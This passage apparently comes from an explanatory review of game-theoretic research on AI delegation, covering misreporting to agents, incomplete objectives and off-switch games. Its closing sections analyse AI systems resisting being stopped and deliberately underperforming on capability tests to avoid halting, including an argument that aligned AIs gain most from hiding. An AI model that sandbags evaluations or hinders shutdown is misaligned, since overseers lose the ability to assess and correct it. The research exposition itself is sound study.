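If one shop raises its markup, the other's best response is to raise its own. Each owner therefore wants an agent that is a little reluctant to sell. In equilibrium, both agents value each sale at 1/11 less than the profit it brings. Markups rise to 0.73, and each owner earns 0.463.

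In this case, the owners gain at the customers' expense. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) also found that distorted objectives move quantity competition closer to perfect competition but price competition closer to collusion. Whether two users both gain from misaligned agents depends on how each agent responds to the other.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

A user who can't choose her agent's objective may still change it through what she tells the agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter some facts about their own payoffs into a learning agent. The agents then play the same game many times. In a typical case, an advertiser enters her key figures on a platform's website, and her agent then bids for her in thousands of auctions.

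The agents in this model minimise regret. An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by playing the same action in every round, given what the others did, minus what it actually earned. If it has earned 40 in 100 rounds and the best single action would have earned 50, its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. An agent is regret-minimising if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

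A user may do better by misreporting her payoffs to such an agent than by telling it the truth. The agent learns to do well by the payoffs she reports, and the other agents learn from what it does, so misreporting changes its behaviour and, as a result, theirs.

Kolumbus and Nisan's first example of quantity competition is the game above with every profit divided by four. The price is 1 − Q and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both users report this cost truthfully, each earns 1/36. If one user instead reports 3/8, her agent produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and she earns 1/32. In equilibrium, both users report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50.

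A user with much lower costs than her rival can keep the gain. Suppose her true cost is 0.2 and his is 0.55. When both tell the truth, she earns 0.147 and he earns almost nothing. If she reports a cost of 0.1, her agent produces so much that his stops producing, and she earns 0.158. He can't counter this, because anything he produced would push the price below his cost.

### A game of opposed interests

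In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both agents repeatedly choose heads or tails. User 1 wants the choices to match and user 2 wants them to differ. Each cell gives user 1's payoff, then user 2's.

| | Agent 2 chooses heads | Agent 2 chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses heads | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses tails | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

Any predictable agent would lose, so in equilibrium both must randomise. An agent randomises only if it expects the same payoff from heads and tails. If agent 2 chooses heads with probability q, agent 1 expects 2q − (1 − q) from heads and −q + (1 − q) from tails. These are equal when q is 2/5. By the same reasoning, agent 1 chooses heads with probability 2/3. User 1 then gets 0.2 per round on average, and user 2 gets 0.33.

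The agents never settle into a steady pattern of play, but their average behaviour comes close to the equilibrium. In a simulation of 50,000 rounds, agent 1 chose heads 66.5% of the time and agent 2 chose heads 40.5%.

Agent 2's probability of choosing heads, q, depends on what user 1 tells her own agent. Suppose she claims that matching on heads is worth only 1 to her instead of 2. Her agent is now indifferent only if q is 1/2, so the agents' play moves q towards 1/2. Agent 2 chooses heads more often, and because a match on heads is really worth 2 to user 1, her average payoff rises to 0.33.

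User 2 can do something similar by misreporting the 3 he gets when his agent chooses heads and hers chooses tails.

| Reports by user 1 and user 2 | Agent 1 chooses heads | Agent 2 chooses heads | User 1's payoff | User 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (both truthful) | 67% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
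| 3 and 1/3 (equilibrium) | 40% | 33% | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When both users report 1, both do better than if they had reported truthfully, but each can gain by changing their own report again. In equilibrium, their payoffs are the same as if both had been truthful. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this holds for every game of this type with two options each.

Both users can also end up better off when they misreport than when they tell the truth. In a third game, user 1 gets 2 if both are truthful. She can raise this to nearly 3.5 by greatly exaggerating one of her payoffs. User 2 then does best to misreport as well, and they end up with nearly 3 and 4.

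### When the truth is best

Kolumbus and Nisan also work out when truthful reports are an equilibrium.

In quantity competition, this happens only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both have costs of zero and so can't report anything lower. In games like heads and tails, it happens only if both agents choose heads equally often in the truthful equilibrium. A third group of games can be solved by repeatedly ruling out options that are worse whatever the other players do. In these games, a user has a reason to misreport if she would gain by moving first and letting the other player respond, as long as the agent lets her misreport enough of her payoffs.

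In a companion paper on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan find that the usual advice on bidding can reverse when learning agents bid for their users. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a person who bids for herself can't gain by bidding anything but her true value. Users of learning agents, however, gain by misreporting their values to their agents. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, a person who bids for herself should bid less than her value, but a user should tell her agent her true value.

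These results rely on the agents' average behaviour approaching a single predictable outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan show that this doesn't always happen in games with more than one possible outcome, where some regret-minimising agents drift back and forth forever. A language model that bargains only once with each customer may not behave like a regret-minimising agent.

The agents in this model are also short-sighted. They never try to influence one another, so the user has to do it by misreporting costs to their own agent. An aligned AI that understood how its rivals learn could produce more without being misled. As with the shortlists, part of the gain from misalignment arises because the aligned AI used for comparison overlooks something.

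A user may have reason to misreport her preferences even when nobody else is involved. Immorlica and colleagues consider an AI whose designer has built in a penalty for certain options. Suppose a booking agent subtracts 20 from the value of any night flight. If the user values a night flight at 100 and a day flight at 90, the agent books the day flight. If she claims to value the night flight at 120, it books the night flight. Her misreport cancels the agent's bias, so she does as well as she would with an aligned AI, but no better. Immorlica and colleagues also show that such misreports can backfire when she doesn't know which options are available.

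### What the other side has to know

In Fershtman and Judd's model, an unfaithful objective that the rival doesn't know about can only hurt the user. Suppose the user has the agent that values each unit at 1/4 more than its profit, but the rival's agent believes the user's agent is faithful and produces 1/3. The user's agent produces 0.458, when 1/3 would maximize her profit, so she earns about 0.095 instead of the 0.111 she would get with a faithful agent.

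The rival must also believe that the user won't change her agent's objective back. Suppose she announces an agent whose objective favors output, and the rival's agent cuts its output to 1/4. If she then secretly restores the faithful objective, her agent produces 3/8 and she earns 0.141, more than the 0.125 she would earn by leaving the announced objective in place. A rival who expects this ignores the announcement and produces 1/3, so she again earns only 1/9.

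Fershtman and Judd argue that managers' contracts meet both conditions reasonably well. Firms seldom change them, and rival managers who compete for long enough learn each other's incentives. Each owner also wants the others to know her manager's incentives.

The other side usually can't see a user's private instruction to an AI agent, and the user can rewrite it in seconds, even in the middle of a negotiation. So if a user selling a machine tells a buyer "my agent never accepts less than 9", the buyer has little reason to believe her. She may be able to make the claim more credible by letting a platform publish the instruction and lock it until the negotiation ends. Even then, the buyer would have to trust the platform and be sure that she can't replace the agent or sell the machine herself.

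An objective that comes from training is harder for the user to change. If thousands of people use the same model, others can learn from experience how it bargains. But the user doesn't choose that objective, her rival may be using the same model, and the provider can change the objective without her consent. Immorlica and colleagues leave open whether handing work to an AI makes a user's commitments more or less credible.

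Learning agents avoid part of the problem because they react to each other's behaviour. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, the rival's agent doesn't need access to the user's report. But the user must keep misreporting long enough for that agent to learn from how her own agent behaves as a result. If she goes back to reporting truthfully, the rival's agent will adapt to that too.

### When every agent is faithful

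AI agents can each be faithful to their own user and still serve the users badly as a group. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates two kinds of failure. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't act as its own user would want, and a cooperation failure occurs when the agents don't work well together. Either can come from poor alignment or poor capabilities.

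In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 and the beachfront 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion lowers the motorway's value to 3 or the beachfront's to 0. Suppose the passengers share their cars' preferences.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3 | 3 | 3 |
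| Motorway | Beachfront | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3 instead of 4. If car 1 were misaligned and preferred the beachfront, the average would rise to 4, but its own passenger would get 2 instead of 3. This is the reverse of quantity competition, where a misaligned agent helped its user and lowered the average.

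Sourbut and colleagues measure each of the four causes of failure on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How similar an agent's preferences are to its user's | How close the agent comes to its best response |
| Collective | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | How close the agents come to the best total payoff they could reach together |

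The paper's main theorem limits how far the users' average payoff can fall below the best possible average. The limit is a sum of terms for the agents' misalignment with their users, their individual mistakes, their failure to cooperate, and any excess weight their objectives give to some users. The paper also proves that in some games the users lose almost as much as they possibly could, even though every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable.

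In the quantity game, the owners' highest possible average profit is 0.125. With two faithful agents, average profit is 0.014 below this maximum, entirely because the agents don't cooperate. The shortfall is 0.031 if one agent places extra value on output and 0.045 if both do.

Sourbut and colleagues checked the theorem on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The users' average payoff rose with every measure. In these small games, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination was easy.

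The theorem concerns the average over all users, and one user can still gain from strategic delegation while that average falls. A user who follows her own interest may therefore choose an agent that makes the average worse. Sourbut and colleagues take the agents as given and don't study how users respond to one another's choice of agent.

### People who act through agents

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people act through an agent instead of making each choice themselves. In bargaining games, people who programmed an agent in advance behaved more fairly than people who played directly.

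Other experiments used a collective-risk game, in which a group has to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when their members chose or programmed agents to play for them. Han and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment because people can't react emotionally to what others do during the game. In one experiment, participants kept aiming for the target even though they could revise their agents' programs between games, and a bad first round discouraged them less than it did people who played for themselves.

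Commitment in these experiments mainly protects people from their own reactions, whereas Schelling's thug works by changing what other people do. The experiments don't show that misaligned agents helped, because participants chose or programmed the agents to carry out their own plans. In the collective-risk games, some participants ended up with much more than others, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

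People may also treat an agent worse than they would treat its user. In some of the experiments, participants cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people, and were keen to exploit agents they expected to be cooperative. Han and colleagues warn that if rules required AI systems to cooperate with everyone, exploiting them could become normal. A user whose agent was known to be agreeable would then have a reason to want a tougher one, as the bakery owner did.

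Language models are now taking on such roles. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) cites recent work on AI advice and delegation in bargaining, consumer decisions and property tax appeals. To test strategic delegation, an experiment would have to give one side's agent an objective different from the user's, vary whether the other side knows about it, and compare the user's own payoff with what a faithful agent gets her. A higher sale price wouldn't be enough to show that a seller gained, because a tough agent also loses some sales.

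The closest parallel to Schelling's thug in Han and colleagues' review is a series of experiments in which people were more likely to behave dishonestly when they could delegate. They preferred agents whose design made them cheat without being explicitly asked, and language models often went along with dishonest requests. A user may gain from an agent that does what she would hesitate to do herself, but here the gain comes from cheating someone else.

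## An AI with an incomplete list of goals and a user who can stop or correct it

A bakery owner who wants a warlike agent chooses its misalignment, but more often a user leaves something out of her instructions by accident. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved because that included his food. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) start from this story in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and ask when an incomplete objective does more harm than good.

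In the model, the user values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. She can't change anything herself, so the benchmark for acting alone is her payoff in the starting state. The AI can change things, but it maximises a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

### A payoff that rises and then falls

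Suppose an AI runs the user's workshop. She values output, x, and the condition of her machines, y, but she tells the AI only to raise output. The workshop starts idle, with x at 0 and y at 4, and each unit of output uses up one unit of condition. A negative y means damage. Her payoff is

(1 − 2^(−x)) + (1 − 2^(−y)),

so each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much to her as the one before.

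| Output | Condition | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

An aligned AI would stop at 2 and 2, which gives her 1.5. The AI with the proxy objective continues past that state because it can still raise output. After four units she is only as well off as she was at the start, and after the fifth she is worse off than she would have been without the AI.

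Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their proxy can include only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the total value of all four eventually falls below its starting level.

### When the loss has no limit

In the workshop, the user's loss grows without limit as the damage increases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this happens for every incomplete proxy. The main condition is that, for any payoff level, the feasible states that give her at least that much lie within a bounded region, so no attribute can grow or shrink forever without eventually taking her payoff below that level. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the AI will push her payoff below any given level.

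The proviso matters in practice. If a safety device kept the machines' condition from falling below 1, the AI would end at 3 and 1, and the user would get 1.38, which is less than an aligned AI would give her but more than she started with.

The main condition holds if three things are true. The user's payoff and the resources used must each be a sum of separate parts, one for each attribute. Each extra unit of any attribute must use at least some fixed minimum of resources. And each attribute's sensitivity, which is the payoff she gains per unit of resources used on it, must never rise as the attribute grows and must shrink towards zero. The workshop meets all three. It would fail the last if a unit of output were always worth 3 to her and a unit of condition always worth 1. Trading a unit of condition for a unit of output would then always gain her 2, so an AI that pursued only output would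 serve her well.

### Limiting what the AI may change

One remedy is to make the AI keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy values the named attributes correctly at those levels, any increase in the proxy raises the user's payoff by the same amount, so she can't lose, though she may gain nothing. In the workshop, raising output always worsens the machines' condition, so the AI could do nothing. With one spare unit of resources, it could raise output to 1 and keep the machines' condition unchanged, which would raise her payoff from 0.94 to 1.44. An aligned AI would raise it to 1.65 by letting the machines' condition decline somewhat to get more output.

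The user doesn't have to work out what the omitted attributes are worth, but the AI must be able to identify which attributes to leave unchanged. That is difficult, since she probably omitted them because they were hard to list or measure. Some researchers have tried limiting how much an AI changes the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

### Correcting the objective as the AI works

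The user can also check on the AI at regular intervals and then keep its objective, replace it or switch the AI off. These checks don't guarantee that she gains if the AI might do anything that raises the proxy, such as wrecking every machine for a tiny increase in output before her first check. Against the worst such AI, her best response is to switch it off at once, which leaves her with no gain.

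Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, so it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as it needs to for the named ones. The user should then name the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. The AI will take resources from things she cares less about and use them for things she cares more about. She must change the objective before this ranking changes. In the workshop, she asks for output until both attributes are at 2. If the AI overshoots, leaving output at 3 and the machines' condition at 1, she can ask it to improve the machines instead, assuming the wear is reversible.

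This remedy requires much more of her. She has to see the omitted attributes, know which ones matter most at the moment, and check often enough. If the AI uses up five units of condition between checks, she is already worse off at her first check than she was at the start.

Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. If the AI leaves unnamed attributes alone and the user names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity at each check, her payoff approaches the aligned-AI benchmark. She never has to write down her whole objective, but she must compare all the attributes at every check.

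### Stopping at the right moment

Even a user who never changes the proxy can get 1.5 from the workshop by switching the AI off when the two attributes are at 2 and 2. As with an acceptance rule for proposals, she only has to judge results. With more attributes, she would usually get less than the aligned-AI benchmark, because the AI's path may never pass through her best state.

She also needs timely information. If reports on the machines arrive only after the AI has used up two more units of condition, she will read "2 and 2" when the true state is 4 and 0, and stopping the AI then gains her nothing. She should stop it earlier if she knows about the delay, but she has no reason to stop it if she sees only the output figures.

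An AI that cares only about output has a reason to prevent the user from stopping it at 2 and 2, because it could still raise output. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their second remedy requires an AI that doesn't hinder the user's corrections.

### Why an AI might let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants what the user wants but isn't sure what that is. The AI is considering an action worth U to her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off. She knows U, so if she is rational, she allows the action whenever U is at least 0.

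Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] to the AI. The best it can do without waiting is the larger of E[U] and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be good or bad for her. The reasoning is the same as in the proof that free advice can't hurt, except that here the AI benefits from the information.

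*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. It believes that the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, the user agrees 60% of the time and then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

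The AI in this game has no interests of its own, but the argument still works if it has some. Suppose it also receives a commission of b for each booking. Asking is then worth 18 + 0.6b to the AI and booking at once is worth 10 + b, so it asks as long as b is below 20, the average harm from the bookings she would refuse. She then gets 18, the same as with an AI that gets no commission. If b is above 20, the AI books at once and she gets 10.

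### When the user makes mistakes

Asking is less useful if the user might give the wrong answer. Suppose the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting, compared with the AI's best alternative, is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is large if the AI is very uncertain and her decision closely follows U. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

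If the AI is certain of U, the first term is zero, and it has no reason to wait for anyone who might overrule it by mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an AI that learns the user's preferences from what she tells it. If she is not fully rational, the AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

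Neth calculates how often the user in the hotel example can give the wrong answer before a fairly confident AI stops asking, assuming a fixed probability of error. The same method gives the limit for the less confident AI.

| AI's belief about the hotel's value | Book without asking | Ask a user who never errs | Asking is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% of the time |
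| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% of the time |

The confident AI gains so little from asking that even a small cost of interrupting her would outweigh it.

If the AI's belief is accurate, booking without asking is better for her on average. But an AI that is confident and wrong can leave her worse off. Suppose it believes the second range but the first is correct, and she errs 5% of the time. It books without asking and she gets 10, instead of the 16.7 she would have got if it had asked. The off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't specify the right objective. Neth points out that they now have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

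Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. An AI that can still book after the user says "no" can't expect to do worse by listening. An AI that defers gives up that freedom, and it may prefer not to if it suspects the user of misspeaking. The argument also assumes that the AI maximises expected payoff and is sure it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, for example, may prefer not to ask.

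Designers could make the AI less certain so that it defers more readily, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An AI that is less certain than the evidence warrants is worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it has many options.

### When the AI knows things the user doesn't

The original game assumes that the user knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI has written code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows their shared payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

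| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she can infer from a question that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. So even when an AI shares a rational user's payoff exactly, she may be better off if it sometimes acts without asking her.

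If the AI could tell her which kind of code it had written, it could always ask, and they would get 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if the user already knows everything relevant the AI knows.

Partial improvements can instead make the AI ask less often. In a second example, the user at first knows only whether her system is some version of 1 or version 2.0, and the AI always asks. When she learns the exact version, the best arrangement is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Giving the AI a few more messages to send can also reduce how often it asks.

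How often an AI asks the user is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves her. But she can't easily tell whether an AI acts without asking because it has more information or because it has different goals. Garber and colleagues also warn that the shared payoff may leave out some of what people care about, in which case the arrangement with the highest payoff may not be the best one for them.

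### Leverage over a more capable AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks the same question about humanity as a whole. A relationship is mutualistic if both sides do better than they would without each other. The human half of this condition is the weak claim. In the model, humans and an AI bargain over one unit of resources. A share of x gives humans a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productively humans can use resources. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had all the resources, so their payoff was 0.63. If AI raises s to 3, humans get the same payoff from a third of the resources.

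Let θ be the fraction of the AI's output that it could produce without human help. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give up at most a share of 1 − θ to keep that help. Assuming humans can do their part with a third of the resources, they can stay above their old payoff only if θ is below two thirds. If the AI doesn't need humans, they must be able to threaten it with losing more than a third of its potential output.

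Leverage makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose humans would lose half of their old payoff if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them little more than the half they would keep, about 0.32, even if it depended heavily on them.

Once humans have no leverage, everything depends on how much the AI cares about them. Let α be the weight it gives to the human payoff and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own goal. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, humans stay above their old payoff only if α exceeds

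κ/(κ + u′),

where κ is how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources, and u′ is what one more unit is worth to humans at the share they need. With s at 3, this is 0.48 if κ is 1, 0.90 if κ is 10 and 0.99 if κ is 100.

These figures depend on the units of the two payoffs, and the rise towards 1 depends on the AI's goal being insatiable. If AI made human resources more productive at the same rate as its own, the required weight would stay at 0.48. Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values. The required weight was at least 0.9 in 42% of them when the value of the AI's goal grew with the AI's capability, and in none when it didn't.

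An AI must also care about humans to accept correction. Suppose humans value control with weight c and would correct the AI with probability ρ if they had full control, and the AI's goal is worth g to it, where g is at most 1. For a powerful AI to leave humans better off than before, the degree to which it cares about them, α, must be at least ρg/(ρg + c). With c at 0.5 and g at 1, this minimum rises from 0.17 when ρ is 0.1 to 0.64 when ρ is 0.9, because the AI loses more by accepting more effective oversight.

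Developers would have to maintain that care as AI systems change. If variants that keep more resources spread faster, a variant that leaves humans nothing has an advantage over one that leaves them a third. If a misaligned variant loses half of its resources when detected, monitors must catch at least two thirds of such variants to stop them from spreading.

### Halting before the AI grows stronger

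Humans may also want to stop an AI because of what it will be able to demand later. Suppose they get 0.5 from today's agreement but expect only 0.3 once the AI is more capable. They halt its development, even if it could then easily give them 0.6. A binding promise of 0.6 would leave both sides better off, but an AI that will be much stronger may be unable to make a promise that humans can rely on.

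More alignment can make this problem worse. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, humans halted development and left both sides worse off in 65% of cases when α was 0, and in 86% when it was 0.8. The better-aligned AI already benefited humans more, so they had more to lose by continuing development. The problem disappeared only when α was above about 0.995.

### Why an aligned AI may hide what it can do

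Humans can halt an AI in time only if they know how capable it is. Mohseni models this as a game in which a user sees the result of a capability test and then either halts the AI or lets it continue. She knows neither its true capability nor its alignment, and the two are independent. A highly capable AI can deliberately do badly on the test, but this lowers its own payoff. The test sometimes detects this, and the user then learns that the AI's capability is high. If she halts the AI, everyone gets a payoff of 0.

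Suppose 20% of AIs are highly capable and half of those are misaligned. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| AI | User's payoff if it continues |
|---|---|
| Low capability | 1 |
| High capability, aligned | 4 |
| High capability, misaligned | −6 |

The user would lose 1 on average by continuing with a highly capable AI, so she halts any AI she knows to be highly capable. Suppose every AI gains 1 if she continues, and an aligned AI also gains whatever the user gains, which is 4 when the AI is aligned. Suppose also that hiding its capability lowers an AI's payoff by 0.1, and that the test detects hiding 20% of the time. A misaligned AI gets 0 if it shows its capability and 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7 if it hides it. An aligned AI gets 0 if it shows its capability and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.1 = 3.9 if it hides it.

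The aligned AI has more reason to hide than the misaligned one. It knows that it would benefit the user, and that she would halt it only because she can't tell the two apart. Since both kinds hide, she can't infer whether an AI is aligned from a poor test result or from catching it hiding. Mohseni cites experiments showing that language models can already be made to underperform on such tests.

The user still lets an AI continue after a poor result, because most AIs with poor results really have low capability. She gets 0.64 on average, compared with 0.8 if every AI took the test honestly. With a reliable test of alignment, she could keep the aligned AIs as well and get 1.2.

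### How much depends on the assumed payoffs

The result survives fairly large changes to these numbers. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AIs that are misaligned | 50% | Below 40%, she lets them all continue, so none needs to hide |
| AIs that are highly capable | 20% | Above 56%, she no longer trusts a poor result, and no equilibrium without randomising exists |
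| Detection rate | 20% | Above 90%, misaligned AIs stop hiding; above 98%, aligned ones do too |
| Cost of hiding | 0.1 | Above 0.8, misaligned AIs stop hiding; above 4, aligned ones do too |

With a detection rate between 90% and 98%, only aligned AIs hide, so catching an AI hiding would be evidence that it is aligned. But this depends on how much each kind of AI values being allowed to continue, which the user can't observe. If continuing were worth 10 to a misaligned AI instead of 1, it would keep hiding until the detection rate reached 99%, and at 98.5% only misaligned AIs would hide.

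The aligned AI doesn't need to value its own continuation to have a reason to hide its capability. If it cared only about the user's payoff, hiding would still be worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.1 to it. It matters more that the AI knows it is aligned. An AI that cared only about her payoff but, like her, saw a 50% chance that it was misaligned would expect to lower her payoff by 1 if it continued. It would show its capability and accept being halted, for much the same reason that an uncertain AI leaves its off switch alone.

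But if only misaligned AIs hid their capabilities, the user would take a high test score as a sign of alignment and let the AI continue. Misaligned AIs would then have no reason to hide them, and she would go back to halting every AI that did well on the test.

The user can also change the payoffs. Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt not depend on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide its capability. Suppose the user offered a restricted role to any AI that admitted high capability, and halted only those she caught hiding it. A misaligned AI would admit its capability if the role was worth more than 0.7 to it. An aligned AI would do so only if the role was worth more than 3.9 to it, including the value it placed on the user's gain.
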